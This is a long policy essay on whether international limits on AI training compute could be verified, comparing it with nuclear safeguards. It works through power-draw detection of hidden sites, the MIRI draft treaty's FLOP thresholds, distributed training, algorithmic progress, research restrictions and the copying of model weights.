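The uranium is more alarming than the AI model. Training DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took nearly twice as much computation as those 140 chips would do in a year. Unless the state had much better methods than DeepSeek had in 2024, its year of training would produce a model no better than a free one. To match the estimated total computation for GPT-5 in a year, the state would need about 7.5 MW, 37 times the power of the centrifuge plant. An AI project of that size is easier to notice than a bomb project, although satellites still can't reliably find a 7.5 MW site.

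Other differences favour the chip operator. At 2025 prices, 140 H100s cost about $4.4 million, while Kemp estimates that a cafeteria-sized enrichment plant costs at least $20 million. Chips also keep improving. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, 200 kW would yield about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year. Centrifuges have improved too, but the FLOP needed for a given capability also falls over time, while the enrichment work needed for a bomb does not.

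Uranium from several plants is easy to combine. A state with five plants like Habib's could collect a year's output from all five in one lorry, but five separate clusters of 140 chips would produce five small models unless they exchanged data throughout training.

### Thresholds in law

Governments have set their general thresholds well above what 200 kW can reach in a year:

- **10^25 FLOP.** The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this level has "high impact capabilities". Its developer has to test it, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.
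- **10^26 FLOP.** California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers above this level to be open about their safety practices and report incidents. It bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations.

An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a specialised model could be dangerous at a smaller size. The order also covered computing clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

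A 90-day run at California's threshold needs 46 MW, which satellites could find, while the same run at the EU's threshold needs only 4.6 MW, which they could easily miss. The EU law regulates companies that want to put models on the European market, so this isn't a flaw in the law. But a treaty that relied on satellites to detect violations couldn't simply adopt the EU's threshold.

The EU's threshold is also fixed while training runs keep growing. Ansari reports that some researchers recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. The act allows changes but contains no formula for them.

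A released model can provide evidence of how large its training run was. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies known to have enough hardware. It then searched public test results for lesser-known models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to be above that level. This method can't find a model its owner keeps secret, and it becomes less reliable as models from smaller runs reach the same scores.

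### Why the MIRI draft goes so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit FLOP instead. They expect models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP to be safe with current methods, but want some margin in case methods improve. Mistakes would also be hard to correct, because once someone had trained a model that was dangerous to run, governments would have to control everyone who ran it as well as everyone who trained new ones.

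The draft has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. An operator can't get around these limits by using less precise numbers, because an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters follows from the FLOP limits. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate about a week and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Inspectors would be wise to plan for a 10^24 FLOP run taking two years rather than five.

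Sixteen chips is also more than almost any hobbyist owns, and a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They still think the limit might have to fall to eight.

Enforcing such limits would take a lot of monitoring. Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to submit the code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the treaty's technical body supervised access to the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, then approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they looked worrying.

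The rules for hardware would be just as strict. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities and submit a list of the chips. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

The draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Without an exemption, a start-up or university group that used 16 chips for a week or two could need signatures from two governments.

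Some nuclear treaties banned only what the parties could detect. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. The MIRI draft instead bases its limits mainly on the harm it aims to prevent, so it forbids a wide range of activity that outsiders would struggle to detect. For example, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could do three times the banned amount of training in 90 days on about 1.5 MW.

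Most research on verification is less ambitious. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider only projects that use thousands of chips. Three thousand H100s running for three months do roughly 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit.

### Longer runs and newer chips

An operator with more time needs fewer chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 3,200 H100s for 90 days, about 800 for a year or about 400 for two years. The power it draws falls from 4.6 MW to 1.1 MW and then to less than 0.6 MW, about as much as many ordinary buildings use.

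Working slowly is a greater disadvantage in AI training than in uranium enrichment. Uranium enriched slowly is as useful as uranium enriched quickly, but a model that takes two years to train may be out of date when it is finished. The operator could have waited a year and started with better chips and methods. A long run also gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to expose it. These drawbacks are probably enough to discourage a company in a commercial race, but they might matter less to a government that only wanted a capable model of its own.

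Newer chips and faster number formats increase what a site of a given size can do. The following estimates are for a 10 MW site over 90 days:

| Assumptions | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 2 × 10^25 |
| H100s, 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation | 5 × 10^25 |
| Chips as efficient as Colossus 2's, 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation | 9 × 10^25 |

The last total is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and close to California's threshold. It assumes everything goes well, which is unlikely for a team that can't openly buy parts or ask suppliers for help. But even the cautious estimate is twice the EU's threshold.

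### Training across several sites

The estimates so far are for training runs with all the chips in one place. Spreading the chips out reduces the power draw at each site but makes training slower and less efficient. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data, and after every step the groups exchange their calculated changes to the model's weights.

Over a normal internet connection, this would be too slow to be practical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. Exchanging one set of changes would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

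DiLoCo, a training method published in 2023, greatly reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. Developers can reduce the traffic further by sending only the largest changes and rounding them heavily.

Training across several sites lowers the model's quality somewhat, because the copies diverge between exchanges. Using eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the computation. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single site to train an equally good model.

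Large companies already train models across several of their own data centres. Google has said it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, at several sites (DCD, *Training Google's Gemini*). Epoch AI puts that model in the same class as GPT-4. OpenAI has confirmed it trained GPT-4.5, released in 2025, across several clusters. These are probably the largest models publicly known to have been trained this way.

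Companies are linking clusters at different sites because any one location is short of power and space. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes new networks that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing to link clusters in different buildings and regions. Epoch AI has considered the case of a 10 GW training run split into ten 1 GW blocks. Splitting a run this way would not help anyone hide it, because each block would be about as large as Colossus 2.

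Slower links are a greater concern for inspectors. Google DeepMind (2026) reported training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In its tests, models trained this way performed as well as conventionally trained ones. The MIRI draft counts separate machines as one cluster if the links between them add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, well above the speed of DeepMind's connections. The draft also covers any chips "networked to perform workloads together", so such a run would still be illegal if the chips together exceeded the limit. But it is much easier for an inspector to measure a cable's speed than to find out whether machines in different cities are working on the same model.

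Several groups have gone further and trained models over the public internet. The table gives their main public runs, with totals from the formula for weights and tokens:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved contributors only |
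| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | About 20 groups, each with at least 8 Nvidia B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 Nvidia A100s in five data centres |

The number of weights can be a misleading measure of a training run's size. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls that run the largest of its kind over the open internet, but it was a test of whether the system worked, and the developers stopped it after about two days to save money. It used about 1/700 of the FLOP used to train Covenant-72B. It ran at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place.

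Pluralis-8B is smaller than Covenant-72B but was trained on much more ordinary equipment. *Agora* (2026) reports that the run lasted 40 days and that anyone could contribute. The developers split the model between machines, so no single participant held all the weights.

Covenant-72B is the largest of the five in FLOP. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) reduced the traffic by a factor of more than 146. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower than Llama 2 on five of the other six tests. The two models also used different training data, so the comparison is little help in working out exactly how much spreading out the training hurt performance. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023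 or 2024, but it is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

These runs show that the method works, but none tested whether it could be kept secret. Covenant's participants exchanged their results through a commercial storage service and posted where to find them on a public network. Eight B200s have more computing power than 16 H100s, so each group on its own would have exceeded the draft's limit for unmonitored chips.

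Rahman's MIRI simulation study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), concludes that splitting large training runs across sites below the proposed registration size looks feasible, though less efficient.

The draft tries to make this harder by limiting memory as well as speed. An unmonitored cluster may have no more than 1,280 GB of memory on its chips, the amount on 16 H100s. This prevents an operator from collecting slow chips with a lot of memory, which could hold a large model without exceeding the speed limit. Baker and colleagues list "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" alongside hidden data centres among the things inspectors would have to rule out.

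The largest training runs over the internet are still far smaller than those of the leading companies. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they used about a thousandth of the computation used for models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also estimated that internet runs had grown by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020, compared with 5 for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

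The first trend may already have slowed. Computation grew less than fivefold a year between INTELLECT-1, which finished in November 2024, and Covenant-72B, which was announced in March 2026 and used about eight times as much.

Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable, and its main doubt is whether such projects can gather enough chips. The best precedent it cites is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, that network could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly as much as GPT-4 took. A volunteer project of that size would almost inevitably be public. A government could use its own chips instead of volunteers', so the slow growth of these projects is only weak evidence about what a state could do.

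### What runs below the line can do today

Remote observation should still detect an attempt to match the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Repeating that run in 90 days would require about 160,000 H100s and 230 MW of power, and spreading it over a full year would still require nearly 60 MW.

Training a model one or two generations older is much easier to hide. About 1,300 H100s drawing 1.9 MW could train DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests in January 2025, in 90 days. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in the same time would take about 2.3 MW. A hidden 10 MW site could therefore complete either run several times in three months, which matters because developers also need computing power for experiments and failed attempts.

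Scher and colleagues say that models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, though they expect this could change. There is little evidence about where between that level and the frontier models become dangerous, and general-purpose chatbots may be a poor guide. The American order's threshold for biological models could be reached by 32 H100s running for 90 days and drawing 46 kW. Satellites would not pick out a site that small, so a rule at that level would depend on companies reporting honestly or inspectors having access.

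Secret training is also worthwhile only if it offers something that public models don't. Anyone can already download gpt-oss-120B, so a state would gain little by secretly reproducing it. It would gain more by training on secret military data or by developing abilities that public models lack. Inspectors couldn't tell from the size of the run which of these the state was doing.

### What training FLOP leaves out

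The total FLOP used for training was a better guide to a model's capability when nearly all the computation went into the first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text. Developers now get much of the improvement from further training after this stage and from letting the model work longer on each answer.

DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with additional training in reasoning. According to figures from Scher and colleagues, the extra training added no more than about a third to the total computation, yet it made the model far better at mathematics. A state that starts from a downloaded model can skip the stage of training that uses the most computation.

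The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP to address this problem. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using those models, but think they can prevent large modifications. This looks optimistic, because sixteen H100s, which the draft would leave unmonitored, could reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months at 40% utilisation, or in about ten weeks on the draft's own assumptions. The cluster limit therefore protects much less against post-training than against training a large model from scratch.

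Post-training is also easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate the model's attempts at a task receive a new version of the model from time to time and send back text. They don't need to exchange weight updates. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that used this method to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines generated the attempts, using four times as much computation as the machines that updated the model.

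Future training runs may become easier to divide between sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, much of the computation in a very large run will probably go into generating training data and attempts at tasks, which is easier to split up than the first stage of training.

The thresholds do not cover computation done after training ends. Scher and colleagues recognise that this could weaken their agreement, since models such as OpenAI's o-series improve their answers by using more computation on each question. The draft also does not cover methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as prompting.

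A small site can run many copies of a large model at once. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so it needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to generate one. At 5% of their top speed, the 140 H100s that run on 200 kW could generate about 95,000 tokens a second, enough for nearly 2,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. None of this computation would count toward the model's training total, however long the copies ran.

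## Algorithmic progress and know-how

As developers find better ways to design models, choose training data and run training, a fixed limit in FLOP allows more capable models and a hidden site of a given size becomes more useful. Inspectors can't count or seal these methods because they are ideas.

### How fast the required computation falls

If a capability takes C0 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years it takes

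C(t) = C0 / g^t.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes 1 / log10(g) years. With g = 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today takes 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after.

Estimates of g differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things. The best-known estimate, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 230 models from 2012 to 2023. Over that period, the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, falling 22,000-fold in total. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. One co-author now calls that assumption clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch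 AI newsletter post that gives personal views. Correcting it could greatly raise or lower the estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b,

where k is the benefit of more computation and b the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta trained each generation with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year. The weak point is k, which rests on twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of about 4 and Llama 3.1 alone about 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

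The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), MIRI's Aaron Scher, who also worked on the institute's draft treaty, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on a combined index of ten tests, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training computation than any earlier model. On the median line, the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the lines gives a factor of 57, which Scher rounds to 60.

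The figure of 60 depends heavily on which lines and models are included. According to the full version of the post, the lines that count towards the average range from about 9 a year to 30,000, and the steepest covers less than seven months. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25. A critic in the comments blamed models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

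Scher and the critic expect similar progress over the coming year. The critic took a DeepSeek model from September 2025, trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and predicted that a model trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP would match its score a year later, a thirteenfold fall. But the critic thinks such falls overstate the real savings, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and newer models often do more computation each time they answer a question. Scher's overall guess for the year is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

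| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Test scores of leading models | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI (the author's best guess) | All stages of training | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | Under 7 months |

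Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is reachable, can often read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, argues that three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress, each a factor of 3 or 4 a year, measure different things. If so, their similarity doesn't confirm them.

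An inspector looking for a secret copy of an existing model should worry about the catch-up rate. The lower rates are a better guide to whether a cap on training would hold back new capabilities. A treaty would probably also slow catch-up after a while, because nobody would be training the large models that followers learn from.

### What happens to a fixed limit

The table shows how much compute developers would have needed, using the methods available when the treaty was signed, to match a later training run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives the time until a run at the limit would be equivalent to one of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

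| Fall per year | After one year | After two years | Time to match GPT-5's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.8 years |
| 6 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.3 years |
| 60 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1 year |

So even at the slowest of these rates, a limit meant to last for decades would be far looser within four years.

The same arithmetic applies to hidden sites. A training run that needs 10 MW today, roughly the limit for satellites, would need only 200 kW, as much as Habib's centrifuge plant, after 3.6 years at a rate of 3 or 2.2 years at a rate of 6. If chips also keep doing 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, those times shrink to 2.5 and 1.7 years. (Centrifuges also cut the electricity needed for enrichment fiftyfold, but that was a single change of technology.)

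Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after two and a half years a single H100 could do the work of the 16 that their draft exempts. They expect ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. They doubt anyone could monitor such machines and think it would be wrong to try.

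The signatories could lower the limit every year to compensate for algorithmic progress, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms improve. If they cut the limit by a factor of 3 each year while algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 6, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. Each cut would also bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself, according to the 2024 paper. That equals nearly two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the steady trend, because a steady trend at least gives warning that a limit is becoming obsolete.

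Changes in AI give regulators reasons both to raise and to lower the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The researchers whom Ansari cites recommend raising it, and the growth of training runs is a reason to do so if a regulator wants to cover only the few largest models. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the law came into force in August 2024 would take only about 10^24 two years later. A regulator who wants to cover everything above a fixed capability should therefore lower the threshold.

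### Why there is nothing to sample

A valuable training method can be simple enough to explain in one sentence. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers with more computation to spend most of it on larger models and less on extra training data. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this correction reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of notable models in 2023. A developer can apply it by changing two numbers in a settings file.

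An algorithmic method may exist only in someone's memory, whereas enriching uranium scatters particles and model weights at least exist as a file. If the method is written down, it may be a few lines of code among millions, and an inspector would have to understand the code to notice it.

Methods also spread through publication and job changes, without any smuggling. Eight Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so any competitor could read about it. By 2023 all eight had left Google, mostly to start or join other AI companies. Leading companies now publish less, but their employees still change jobs and take what they know with them.

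Better training data probably accounts for part of what researchers call algorithmic progress, according to Epoch AI's post. If better algorithms alone had raised efficiency tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that developers have replaced random web pages with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions.

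Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated improvements in models from improvements in data between 2019 and 2025. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data accounts for most of the progress up to 2024.

Training data would give inspectors slightly more to look for than an idea would, such as the invoices and contractors involved when companies pay for it. One supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. But the data itself is easy to hide. The 18 trillion tokens used to train Marin's largest model would take up about 72 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on three large hard drives.

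A finished model can provide indirect evidence of a new method. If it scores far better on tests than known methods allow for the declared computation, the developer has an undisclosed method, has understated the computation or has tuned the model to the tests. Inspectors would have to work out which, and could do so only for models they were allowed to test.

### Bomb designs and practical skill

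Governments have also failed to contain knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and by 1967 they had a design that experts judged workable. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it handed over drawings of a Chinese bomb that it had obtained from Khan's network. Investigators later found other designs on network members' computers, and nobody could say who else had copies.

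Safeguards survived these leaks because they track the material, and a design is useless without it. The need for practical skill gave some further protection. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that written instructions are rarely enough because much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working together and can't fully write it down. When the Soviet Union moved production of anthrax weapons to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff needed years to make the process work, even with the original instructions and help from its developers.

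Nuclear weapons makers have had similar trouble. In the 2000s the United States found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material in one of its warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. When engineers reproduced it, they discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised.

Small teams in many countries learned to build centrifuges for themselves, according to Kemp's history. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on tacit skill as a barrier. Inexperience can delay a competent government for years, but it probably won't stop one.

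Training a large AI model takes tacit skill too. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget. But an AI developer can often download code that already works, whereas someone with a bomb design still has to cast metal and shape explosives. Marin's public training logs also record some of the problems that papers tend to leave out. The need for tacit skill is therefore likely to be a weaker barrier in AI than in weapons, especially for developers who only want to repeat what others have done.

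The larger difference is how far knowledge can replace material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.2 kg of plutonium, and the US government later declassified the fact that 4 kg can be enough. By those figures, better design saved about a third of the material. AI methods that improve by a factor of 3 a year save the same share of computation in about five months. Nobody knows of a minimum amount of computation comparable to a critical mass. Scher and colleagues suspect that much more improvement is possible, because people learn from far less data than current models do.

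### Whether new methods need large experiments

Chip limits might slow the search for better methods as well as their use. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and results from small models don't always hold for large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale. Other methods work only on larger models. Epoch AI's post suggests that the training methods behind reasoning models would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

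Gundlach and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence. They trained small models, removing one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation each model needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes since the LSTM, the leading language model design before the transformer, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates for changes they didn't test, the team could explain a gain of only about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 paper.

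They think the gap closes at larger scales. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. If that trend continued to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the early transformer's advantage would be 352 times. Multiplying this by 3.7 for rebalancing data and model size and by 2.6 for everything else gives a total gain of about 3,360 times, or a factor of 2.1 a year since 2012. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20 times.

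If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few inventions at ever larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers couldn't use methods that help only in large runs, and might never discover them.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the results for 2023 extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation that Epoch AI's post calls heroic. The experiments didn't test better data or reinforcement learning. The team also acknowledges that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's results.

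Algorithmic gains depend on scale, but that would also do little to protect a treaty with low limits. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a little over three weeks. Because the transformer is already public knowledge, a run of that size would get the full 3,360-fold benefit. Only future methods that need even larger runs would be unavailable.

Some evidence, however, suggests that progress can continue with limited compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI examined 36 innovations used in two leading models and estimated that about half could have been developed even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. The result supports MIRI's case for restricting research, but it is based on actual innovations rather than a long extrapolation. In its post, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had recently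 improved over a year in which training runs grew little, and attributed the improvement mainly to better data.

Chip limits would probably slow the search for new methods considerably but not stop it. A declared data centre would still have plenty of capacity for experiments. With 20,000 H100s, an operator could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, the draft's threshold for requiring approval, every 21 minutes, or about 25,000 a year.

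### Restricting research

Because limits on chips would leave so much room for better methods, the MIRI draft restricts the research itself. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the limits last. They also worry about entirely different approaches to AI that might need far less computation. The restrictions would cover four kinds of work:

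- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train across scattered sites or otherwise get around the limits
- better techniques for making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify each research topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue to work on controlled topics under monitoring. Governments would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing prohibited research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

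Scher and colleagues cite American precedents for keeping ideas secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The draft also cites export rules that restricted encryption until 1996, a less encouraging precedent because the government failed to contain the RSA algorithm.

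Evidence of violations would come mainly from people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones. The international body would track where those researchers worked, and auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. Inspectors at declared data centres would also treat an unapproved training method as a sign of forbidden research.

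The plan depends on having few people to watch. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models, got 2,708, and estimated that the top companies have around 5,000 in total. They think only hundreds of these are critical. Interviewing that many people is manageable, but it is uncertain whom to include. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Contributor lists also name only people who worked on the last generation of models, so they could miss a student with an important idea.

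Interviews have a poor record where the government is hostile. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors had the right to interview scientists in private, but many scientists insisted on bringing a witness or a tape recorder. The interviews did not settle whether Iraq had active weapons programmes, even though it turned out to have none. The draft would let a researcher's own government supervise the interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct, and few people would admit to a secret state project in front of their own officials.

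Interviewers and auditors would also learn the methods they were trying to contain. The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem by letting only experts from countries that already have the bomb examine bomb designs. The United States and China would have no such neutral experts, because each would send people who could go home and use what they learned.

The forbidden research would also be hard to define. A method for training a medical model with half the data might work just as well for a general-purpose model, and the researcher may not know this in advance. The draft leaves such cases to the international body, which would need to review a large amount of ordinary science. Critics could reasonably fear that governments would use a register of researchers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues accept that their system could be abused, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate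 power even more dangerously.

Staff lists would become less useful if AI models did more of the research, because inspectors could not track copies of a model through conferences and job changes as they could researchers. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of advancing the field much, but inspectors would have to reassess this with each generation. Epoch AI's post puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in efficiency within a year at about 15% if AI took over the research completely. With that gain, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 10^29 FLOP using the old methods.

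Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, which need many researchers and chips. They are less confident that agencies would notice small teams using ordinary computers to develop a different approach to AI. Such a team would have no unusual equipment, power use or purchases for an inspector to find, so discovering it would depend largely on a report from someone who knew about the work.

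## Copying model weights

Unlike training methods, model weights are always stored as files on hardware, so a developer can lock them up much as a government locks up plutonium. Locking up weights helps inspectors less than locking up plutonium does, because anyone who can read the file can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original.

### Theft that leaves nothing missing

Material accounting can reveal the theft of a kilogram of highly enriched uranium because the store then holds a kilogram less. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors who list every file at the site will find nothing missing. The computer may have logged the copying, but an administrator can switch logging off, and the site's logs will not record any copies the thief later makes from the first one.

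Deletion is just as hard to check. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around the time it joined the NPT in 1991. IAEA inspectors could test its account afterwards. They used the enrichment plant's records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it should have produced, and compared that with the uranium South Africa showed them. The figures didn't match perfectly, but the inspectors found no sign that any significant amount was missing.

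A developer who promised to delete a dangerous model could let inspectors watch the erasure of every drive on the site, but the inspectors still wouldn't know whether an employee had a copy at home. Training records wouldn't help, because one training run can yield any number of copies. A treaty can require states to delete a model, but inspectors can't verify the deletion the way they can verify that a state has given up its uranium.

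### One terabyte and eight chips

A model with one trillion weights, at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up one terabyte. Over an internet line that carries one gigabit a second, which many households can buy, the transfer time is

8 × 10^12 bits / 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. The file also fits on a solid-state drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, which would set off no radiation alarm at a border.

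To run the model, the chips have to hold all its weights in memory. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, holds 141 GB. A server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, enough for the model and about 128 GB of conversations. It draws roughly 12 kW, including other computing equipment.

Training such a model takes far more hardware than running it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion weights, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. That much computation would occupy about 4,800 H100s for 90 days and draw 7 MW. Someone who receives a copy of the weights needs one six-hundredth as many chips to run the model as the developer needed to train it.

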